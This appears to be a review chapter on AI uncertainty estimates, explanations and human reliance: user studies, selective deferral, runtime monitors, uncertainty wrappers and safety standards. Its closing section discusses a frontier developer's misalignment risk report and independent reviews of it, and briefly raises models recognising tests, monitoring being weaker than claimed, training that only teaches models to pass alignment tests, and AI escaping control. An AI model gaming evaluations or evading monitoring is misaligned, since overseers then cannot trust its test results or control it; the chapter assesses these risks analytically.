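In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a confidence score led people to follow an income-prediction model more selectively. In the second, nine people did the same task with a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. The chart showed which attributes pointed to an income above $50,000 and which pointed to one below it. The researchers compared these people with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw only the model's prediction and one that also saw its confidence.

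People who saw the chart switched to the model's prediction less often than those who saw its confidence. They also switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence, much like those who saw only the prediction. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, though the chart may have lowered it.

The chart did contain the model's confidence, but in a form few people would recognise. Shapley values add up to the model's output, so a model is close to undecided when the orange and blue bars have nearly the same total length. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people looked instead at whether the main reason made sense. In their two examples of low-confidence predictions, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, a sensible reason that also appears in the charts for confident predictions. The radiologist's list, which has the specks at the top,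 has the same weakness.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran similar comparisons with 20 people per group instead of nine. In one, people tried to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes, for ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. People were right 24.6% of the time without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with its answer. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each option made no significant difference.

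When the AI was wrong, people shown the probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people shown the written explanation. However, the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups also received answers from different AI models, so one group may have faced mistakes that were easier to spot.

Cohen and colleagues then used ten questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a US entrance exam that tests verbal logic. This time one model, GPT-5, supplied all the answers and probabilities, and six of the ten answers were again correct.

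| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and only they did better than the AI alone. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so the explanations did more than persuade them to agree. A likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument against the question, which they can't do with a probability. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

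It is less clear why the AI's explanations worked better than the expert's. The level of detail may have mattered more than who wrote them, because Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), where each was at most two sentences long.

### Reasons in addition to a score

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who can already see an AI's confidence. They saw a problem with earlier studies that reported a benefit from explanations, because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people and would have done better working alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

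In that situation, explanations can raise accuracy simply by making people agree more. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right a fraction a of the time. If explanations raise agreement by r points when the AI is right and by w points when it is wrong, accuracy changes by

a × r − (1 − a) × w.

If an AI is right 87% of the time and people agree with it 10 points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy rises by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points, even though they have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

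Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive, and the AI was right on 42. In the third, they answered 20 LSAT questions, and the AI was right on 13. One group of about 100 people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and other groups of about that size also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

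On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted reasons for the answer were right 88% of the time. Given the group sizes and the standard deviations of individual scores (5 and 6 points), the 95% interval for the effect of the explanation is roughly −2.5 to +0.5 points, so a large benefit is very unlikely on this task. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

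On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a rise of one percentage point in agreement with its right answers offset a rise of about five points in agreement with its wrong ones. In a hospital, overall accuracy could likewise stay the same while radiologists missed more of the classifier's mistakes.

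On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw the explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants saw the right answer after each review, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less. They also reported ignoring it more often than people did on the other tasks.

Bansal and colleagues also tried varying the explanation with the AI's confidence. When its confidence was above about 89%, people saw reasons only for its answer. Below that level, they also saw reasons for the alternative. The lower-confidence half of the reviews contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes, so low confidence was a good guide to which answers to check. People agreed with the AI less often in that half, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Of the 25 lower-confidence answers,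 18 were right, so disagreeing helped only if people picked out the wrong ones.

### Reasons for the doubt itself

All of the explanations so far give reasons for the AI's answer. Explaining the AI's uncertainty might work better, because it directs attention to what could be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test. In it, 208 people assessed eight factual claims with the help of a language model, which gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty score. One group saw only the verdict and score. A second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the uncertainty, produced with the phrase-pair method of Sun and colleagues. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used.

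One claim was that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. The model's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation was that a well-placed windmill can produce that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed one phrase that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it.

Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The AI was wrong on half the claims.

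| | Score only | Score and verdict explanation | Score and uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| – when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| – when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| – when its certainty was high | 64% | 66% | 58% |
| – when its certainty was low | 44% | 50% | 46% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they used the prediction. People in all three were 37 to 39 percentage points more likely to use a right prediction than a wrong one, so neither explanation noticeably improved their ability to tell the two apart. People shown the uncertainty explanation used wrong predictions least often, but they also used right ones least often. Some participants found this explanation contradictory, which is understandable when one numbered point raises the certainty and the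 next lowers it.

The explanations did change how much people read. Someone who opens fewer documents and relies on the AI equally well saves time, so the explanations may have made people more efficient. But the study doesn't show how accurately people would have judged the claims, because "do more research" is neither right nor wrong. Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether the claims were true or false, but changed the question after early testers concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the same paper, so these results come from a single experiment.

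A much smaller study had more favourable results. Wang and colleagues tested explanations from egRUE, their uncertainty estimate that assigns a share of the uncertainty to each feature, with five medical experts. The experts saw nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. The model was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts rated how far they agreed with each classification, then saw the explanation of the uncertainty and reported whether it had changed their confidence.

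The experts agreed with a wrong classification in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But for half of those responses the uncertainty score was low, so an expert who followed it would have agreed. Nobody judged the images without a score, so the study can't show whether the scores reduced or increased overreliance.

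The explanations mostly raised the experts' confidence in correct classifications and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong classifications with low uncertainty, the changes were mixed. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong answer because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts about the image. An explanation of uncertainty can therefore persuade people because it seems sensible, even when the model's uncertainty estimate is much too low.

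Every expert saw the score first and the explanation second, and the study had no control group, so looking at the image again might have changed their confidence even without an explanation. After seeing the explanation, the experts reported only their confidence, not a new decision.

In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The 27 participants answered visual puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation of that answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. The explanations were for the AI's answers, not its uncertainty.

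Counterfactuals can also explain a model's confidence, by showing how a case would have to differ for that confidence to change. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023), people who saw these explanations understood the model better and trusted it more than people who saw no explanation. Better understanding is useful, but greater trust helps only if the model is trustworthy.

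### Why the results differ

Part of the reason is probably that people and the AI often find the same cases hard, as Zhang and colleagues suspected in their study. Bansal and colleagues' results fit this. The AI was right about many cases that people struggled with on the beer reviews and the LSAT, but few on the book reviews. Showing people the AI's answer and confidence raised their accuracy over working alone by 20.1% on the LSAT but by only 2.2% on the book reviews. However, shared errors don't explain why explanations added nothing on the beer reviews and the LSAT, where the errors of people and the AI overlapped less.

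Persuasion explains more of the pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Theta never stated its confidence, so the experiment is evidence only about reasons.

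| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points when the answers had no sources, because agreement with right answers rose more than agreement with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by about 1 point when the answers had sources. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers were shown alone, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

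Fluent text is less persuasive when readers can see a mistake in it. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The questions themselves may account for some of this gap, because there were only three and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. Still, the result fits the LSAT finding that explanations can help people catch mistakes when they can check the steps.

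Access to evidence also seems to matter. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones when they were given sources. Explanations did not have this effect. People opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but this may be because more careful people are more likely to click. In Warren and colleagues' study, the documents were in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. The researchers suggest that this access made up for differences between the explanations. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because every group had the documents.

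However, having the evidence on the screen is not always enough for people to catch the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' participants had the full text of every review, yet explanations led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes on beer reviews. The researchers point out that a reader may stop at a highlighted sentence of praise and miss a negative ending. In both studies, then, participants may have relied on the explanation instead of doing some of the reading. How much harm this does probably depends on what the explanation leaves out.

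Small samples could explain some of the disagreement, since a study with five experts or groups of nine can easily give a misleading result. But Bansal and colleagues' finding on the beer reviews has a narrow interval, so it can't be explained this way.

Explanations can also look better than they are when a study relies on people's ratings. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations of the beer reviews rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Some studies collect only ratings. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) compared 96 people who saw two digit-reading models' accuracy figures with 100 who also saw a map of the images each model was uncertain about. One model was uncertain about badly written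 digits, and the other about clearly written ones. Participants rated the models' trustworthiness and their own satisfaction with the explanation, but never had to decide whether a model had read a particular digit correctly.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

No experiment that tested confidence covered all four combinations of confidence and reasons. The table shows how many people saw each display, all of which included the AI's answer.

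| Experiment | Neither | Confidence | Reasons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 9 | – |
| Bansal and colleagues, each task | – | about 100 | – | about 100 per type of explanation |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | 20 | 20 | 20 per type | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 20 | 20 | 20 per type | – |
| Warren and colleagues | – | 69 | – | 139 |

A better experiment would include all four groups, with the same model and cases. It would split the people who see reasons into those who get reasons for the answer and those who get reasons for the doubt. Another group should see a dummy explanation that is equally long and fluent but only restates the answer. If the dummy raised agreement as much as the real explanations did, the effect of the real ones would be mostly persuasion.

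The researchers should also let only half of each group open the underlying evidence, to test Warren and colleagues' suggestion directly. They would need cases where the AI is wrong but confident and cases where it is wrong and unsure, because there is little uncertainty to explain when the model reports none. Testing other people on the same cases without the AI would show which of its mistakes people can correct.

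Participants should record a judgement before they see the AI's answer and another afterwards. The main result should be the accuracy of the final judgement, reported separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, so that an improvement in one group can't hide a decline in the other.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Unaided people's scores on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of 9 points. With that much variation, researchers need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. They need about 280 per group for the same chance of detecting that reasons help 3 points more when the confidence is shown than when it isn't.

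## How do uncertainty estimates enter an argument that a system is safe?

Developers usually bring uncertainty estimates into a safety argument as a way to catch mistakes before they do harm. Such an argument often takes the form of a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the breast-cancer classifier, the central steps might be these:

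1. The classifier reports high uncertainty in the cases it may get wrong.
2. Those cases go to a fallback, such as a radiologist who reads the scan without the classifier's help.
3. The fallback handles them correctly.
4. The errors that remain are few and mild enough to accept.

Most of the engineering supports the first step. But the second can fail because the hospital has too few radiologists, and the result depends as much on the third step as on the first.

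### Deferring 2,000 cases out of 10,000

Suppose the classifier reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong. The hospital defers the 2,000 most uncertain cases to radiologists, and these contain 350 of the errors. The classifier answers the other 8,000 itself (an acceptance rate of 80%) and gets 150 (1.9%) of them wrong.

A developer could truthfully report that selective prediction cut the classifier's error rate from 5% to 1.9%. But the hospital should also count the radiologists' errors on the 2,000 deferred patients, because those patients need a correct diagnosis too.

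| | Classifier's errors | Radiologists' errors | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 500 | – | 5.0% |
| 2,000 deferred, radiologists wrong on 10% | 150 | 200 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 deferred, radiologists wrong on 20% | 150 | 400 | 5.5% |
| After a shift, classifier alone | 1,000 | – | 10.0% |
| After a shift, 2,000 deferred, radiologists wrong on 10% | 700 | 200 | 9.0% |

Before the shift, deferring the 2,000 cases helps only if the radiologists get fewer than 350 of them wrong, because the classifier itself gets 350 (17.5%) wrong. The hospital can't infer this from the radiologists' 5% error rate on ordinary scans, because the deferred scans are unusually hard for the classifier and people often struggle with the same cases.

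In the last two rows, the hospital has bought a new scanner. The classifier now makes 1,000 errors, and only 300 of them are among the 2,000 most uncertain cases. Choosing 2,000 cases at random would have caught about 200 errors. The error rate on accepted cases rises from 1.9% to 8.75%, but the hospital may not notice, because it still defers 2,000 cases. To find out, it would have to compare a sample of accepted cases with later diagnoses. In a sample of 200, it should expect about 4 errors with the old scanner and 17 or 18 with the new one.

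The hospital could instead defer every case above a fixed level of uncertainty. After a shift in the data, the number of deferred cases might then jump from 2,000 to 6,000. The jump would be a useful warning, but the same radiologists would have a third as much time for each scan and would probably make more mistakes.

The fourth step depends on what kind of errors remain. If 15 of the 150 accepted errors are missed cancers and 135 are false alarms, and a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the missed cancers account for 1,500 of the 1,635 units of loss. Halving the false alarms would cut the number of errors by 45% but the loss by only about 4%.

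### A test on unfamiliar students

Thuy and Benoit tested selective prediction under increasing distribution shift. Their neural networks predicted whether students on free online courses would earn a certificate, based on the students' activity on the course website and some personal details. They trained the networks on 2,000 students from an introductory computer science course that MIT ran in autumn 2012. They then tested the networks on other students from the same term, on students who took the course the following spring, and on students of a Harvard course, "The Ancient Greek Hero".

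They compared an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, which made 128 predictions per student, and with a deep ensemble of ten networks. The accuracies before any deferral were as follows.

| Test students | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same term | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Same course, next term | 63.9% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| "The Ancient Greek Hero" | 27.9% | 45.1% | 31.0% |

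On the Harvard course, 72% of the students had one outcome, and the networks mostly predicted the other. The ordinary network became more confident as students became less familiar. It gave many of the Harvard students an uncertainty of exactly zero. Deferring its "most uncertain" cases therefore amounted to picking cases at random, and its accuracy on the rest stayed near 28%.

The uncertainty of the other two methods rose with the shift, as the first step of the safety argument requires. When the researchers deferred the most uncertain 95% of the Harvard students, the ensemble was correct for about 95% of the rest, and dropout for about 80%.

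This is good evidence that an ensemble can give a warning where an ordinary network gives none, but much weaker evidence that deferral makes the system usable. With 1,000 students, the ensemble would predict outcomes for 50 and leave 950 to an expert, which may be too few predictions to justify using the model on this course. Choosing 95% as the level also required knowing which Harvard students had earned certificates, and a university wouldn't have that information midway through a new kind of course.

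Thuy and Benoit used two further measures to decide how many cases to defer. Classification quality is the share of cases in which the system either accepts a right answer or defers a wrong one. For the 10,000 scans, it is (7,850 + 350) / 10,000 = 82%. Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to right answers among deferred cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases. Here it is (350 / 1,650) / (500 / 9,500) = 4.0.

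Classification quality would be 95% if the hospital deferred no scans, so by that measure it should defer none. The measure treats an unnecessary review as equally bad as an accepted mistake, which is wrong for cancer screening. Thuy and Benoit give more weight to accuracy on the accepted cases and say that the right level depends on the consequences of errors and the expert's budget. On the Harvard course, the ensemble's classification quality peaked at 0.80 when it deferred 80% of students, which implies it was still wrong about more than a fifth of the students it accepted.

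No experts took part in the experiment, and every deferred mistake counted as a success. The study therefore tested whether the uncertainty estimates could be used to find errors, but did not test whether experts would correct them.

### Monitors and wrappers

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a model in use and triggers a fallback. One kind looks for cases close to the boundary between two answers, such as the woman with dense tissue. Another looks for cases unlike the training data, such as the 32-year-old. A third kind is a separate model trained on the monitored model's past errors. It can catch some confident mistakes, provided they resemble mistakes the developers have already found.

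The fallback can also be an automatic change in the system's behavior. A driver-assistance system can't wait for an expert when its estimate of the distance to the next car is uncertain, but it can slow down and leave a larger gap. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) is about designing such responses. How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the situation. For example, a 5% chance of misjudging the distance matters less at walking pace than at 120 km/h.

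Michael Kläs and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering designed the uncertainty wrapper, which works from outside a model to estimate how likely the model's output is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the wrapper's two parts. One estimates whether a case falls within the scope developers built the model for. The other uses a decision tree to estimate how input quality affects the error rate. The tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan is blurred.

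The wrapper reports an upper bound on the chance of error instead of a best guess. In this approach, an estimate is "dependable" if it is a justified upper bound at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the classifier makes no errors on 300 sharp test scans. The best guess for its error rate on sharp scans is 0%. But if the true rate were 1%, it would still have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1%. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 scans without an error.

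If there is also a 2% chance that a woman's scan is out of scope, and the hospital cautiously counts every out-of-scope answer as wrong, the upper bound on her chance of a wrong answer becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%.

An assessor can check such a number by counting errors in each group, which is harder to do with the spread of an ensemble. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* also cites a comparison with deep ensembles in which wrappers were especially useful under poor conditions, such as limited training data. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied a wrapper to flow cytometry, which uses lasers to identify cells.

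The groups are also the method's weak point. A scan just over the threshold for "blurred" may get a much higher bound than one just under it, which is the problem of hard boundaries named in the study's title. The bound is also an average over the group. If there is no question about the scanner's label, sharp scans with and without the label get the same bound, even if nearly all the errors are on scans with it.

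Researchers also need a way to score these estimates that reflects safety. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

Variance depends only on the model's error rate, resolution measures how well the estimates separate risky cases from safe ones, and unreliability measures miscalibration. The paper separately reports the share of unreliability that comes from overconfidence. This is sensible because underestimating an error rate is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

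Even so, a serious mistake can have little effect on the Brier score. Suppose the hospital correctly estimates an error rate of 17.5% for the 2,000 deferred scans, but estimates 1% for the 8,000 accepted ones when the true rate is 1.9%. It expects 80 errors among the accepted scans and gets 150, yet the Brier score rises by only about 0.00006, or 0.14% of its value, because the score squares a difference that is already small. For rare errors, a bound on the error rate is more informative to an assessor.

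### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2022, extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss. A developer can use it to choose the threshold for deferral if, for example, the hospital wants no more than 1.5% of all cases to end in an accepted error.

1. Collect 1,999 calibration cases with known diagnoses.
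2. For each possible threshold, count the cases that the classifier would accept and get wrong. Call this number K.
3. Choose the loosest threshold at which (K + 1) / (1,999 + 1) is at most 1.5%, and at which every stricter threshold also passes. This means that K can be no more than 29.

The added 1 allows for the worst outcome in the next patient's case, which is that the classifier accepts the case and gets it wrong. If she comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance of this is at most 1.5%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

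The guarantee covers accepted errors as a share of all cases (150 in 10,000, or 1.5%), not as a share of accepted cases (150 in 8,000, or 1.9%). A classifier that accepted only 200 of 10,000 cases and got 150 of them wrong would also meet the 1.5% target, but 75% of its accepted answers would be wrong, so nobody should rely on them. The method works directly for the first quantity because a stricter threshold cannot increase the number of accepted errors. The error rate among accepted cases can go up or down as the threshold tightens, so controlling it takes a different method. Neither guarantee holds with the new scanner, for the same reasons that coverage fails under distribution shift.

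### What safety standards require

Safety standards concern the risk that remains in the whole system, and good calibration alone is not enough to meet the main standards for vehicles, aircraft and medical devices.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. A neural network that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian may have no such fault, because it is working as its developers built it. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Manufacturers have to look for situations that trigger dangerous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, including from situations they have not thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies these ideas to AI components and calls for a structured argument that the components are safe.

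Meeting such requirements is difficult because researchers have not agreed on what evidence is needed. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that safety engineers had not yet set detailed criteria for the evidence in safety arguments. Machine-learning researchers had been improving one property at a time, and it was unclear whether their results would together make a system acceptably safe. The paper predicts that safety arguments for machine learning, unlike those for traditional software, will need statistics about how often the system still fails.

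Aviation is an example of how much testing those statistics can take. For large airliners, European and US regulators require that no single failure be catastrophic and that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. By the reasoning used for the 300 scans, showing that rate through testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Engineers therefore rely on independent backups and limits on what each component can do. An uncertainty monitor can be one of these safeguards, but multiplying its failure rate by the model's is valid only if the two fail independently. An ensemble whose members all learned the same shortcut doesn't meet that condition.

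In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model should operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The agency also asks that users get an indication of how reliable an output is, and lists this among its explainability objectives.

For medical devices, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria they set themselves, and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. In 2021, regulators in the US, Canada and the UK published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team". In the screening example, the 3.5% and 5.5% describe the team's performance, while the 1.9% describes only the classifier's.

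### Errors that no threshold will catch

Uncertainty can trigger a fallback only when the model is uncertain. The 150 accepted errors are by definition ones the classifier was comparatively sure about. Suppose 100 of them come from the label one scanner prints on its images, and the classifier is 99% confident in each. The hospital would have to defer nearly every scan to catch them with a stricter threshold.

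Explanations are useful here during development. If a feature attribution suggests that the classifier relies mostly on the label in the corner of the image, and covering the label confirms this, a developer can retrain the classifier on images without labels. If that fixes all 100 errors and changes nothing else, the total error rate falls from 3.5% to 2.5%, assuming radiologists are wrong on 10% of deferred cases.

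In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and others reported that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. They found the problem by examining heatmaps, then confirmed it by adding the tag to a picture of a sports car, which the classifier labelled as a horse.

In one of Abeyrathna and Hafver's examples, explaining the uncertainty helped more than the threshold did. Their randomised bankruptcy model sorted its 250 companies as follows.

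| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 196 | 2 |
| Not confident | 0 | 52 |

The uncertainty appears to detect errors very well, because deferring 52 companies would catch 52 of the 54 mistakes. However, the researchers trained the model on these same companies, so the figures probably overstate its performance. A hospital or bank that relied on the threshold would also keep deferring the same kind of case, whereas the rule linking the uncertainty to average competitiveness shows developers which cases to work on. Abeyrathna and Hafver propose a loop in which uncertain cases go to an expert and the expert's knowledge goes back into the model, but the two mistakes the model made confidently would never enter that loop.

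To find confident mistakes, developers have to examine explanations of confident predictions, including ones that look right. This can reveal a shortcut, but finding none is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a developer checks the attributions for 200 randomly chosen predictions and finds no shortcuts, and would have recognised any that the attributions showed. At 95% confidence, shortcuts could still be behind up to 1.5% of predictions. That is 150 of 10,000 scans, enough to account for every accepted error. The true figure could be higher if the attributions are unfaithful.

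### How sure is the assessor?

The classifier's 99% confidence in its answer for one scan is different from an assessor's confidence that the hospital's safety case is right. An assessor can be very sure that the fallback catches the scans the classifier is unsure about, even if there are many of them. And if the classifier outputs 99% for every scan, the assessor may still have no idea whether to believe that figure.

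Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd examine the assessor's doubts in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (2023). They look for weaknesses in three places:

- **The context.** The safety case for the classifier might assume that the hospital will use it only on women over 40.
- **The evidence.** Some of the diagnoses in the test data may be wrong.
- **The inference.** A low error rate on last year's scans may not imply a low rate next year.

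They conclude that a safety argument needs both qualitative reasoning and quantitative evidence, and that developers should keep revising it after the system is in use.

For very small risks, the assessor's doubt can matter more than the figure in the safety case. Suppose the case concludes that the system causes serious harm in 1 of 10,000 uses. The assessor is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the rate would be 1 in 100 if it isn't. The overall risk is

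0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

which is six times the stated figure, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point about estimates of unlikely disasters in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). More decimal places in the classifier's uncertainty estimates would hardly affect the result.

Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish arguments about catastrophic risk, and nearly all the uncertainty in these arguments is the assessor's. One of the risks is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A confidence threshold does little to reduce this risk, because a model might pursue such an aim with high confidence.

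Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses its uncertainty in words. It argues that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour throughout and that the company has failed to notice. If a model did have such misalignment, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The steps resemble those in the hospital's argument, with the company's tests as the detector and its monitoring and security as the fallback.

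The "very unlikely" rating rests on four weaker claims that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One is based on experience with earlier models, and the others on experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training that these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an assessor begins at even odds, and each piece is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces reduce the chance of misalignment to 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. If the same blind spot affects all four, so that they amount to one piece, the chance is still 25%. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

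METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because of the limits on what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

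These two judgements are consistent, because a best guess can be right even when the argument for it is poor. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much a reassuring result should lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of high risk at 10% before reading the report. If the methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, reading one lowers that chance only to 8.6%. If they would produce a reassuring report only 5% of the time when the risk is high, the chance falls to 0.6%.

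The reason for the agreement also won't hold for long. An argument that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model, whereas an argument based on good safeguards might not.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers say Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

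METR has also reached split verdicts on the risk that AI models will automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used much more of the company's private data. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

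More access may not be enough to settle such questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. An assessor of the breast-cancer classifier can compare 200 accepted cases with later diagnoses, but nobody has a similar record of catastrophes with which to check how often the ones that companies rate "very unlikely" occur.

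## Does reporting uncertainty make an AI system trustworthy?

Reporting uncertainty does not by itself make an AI system trustworthy. Accurate uncertainty estimates help people decide when to rely on a system, but a system that provides them can still base a decision on an improper reason or leave nobody responsible for its mistakes. People's trust in a system also does not show that the system deserves it. In surveys, adding a range to a statistic hardly changes how much people trust the statistic.

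### What the claim rests on

Papers that combine uncertainty estimates with explanations often promise trustworthy AI. *Position Paper* (2025), for example, presents its proposal as a contribution to "trustworthy medical AI by bridging explainability and uncertainty". Its abstract lists a mapping of medical uncertainty onto technical concepts, research directions and guiding principles. These may give good reason to expect a benefit, but they don't measure whether there is one.

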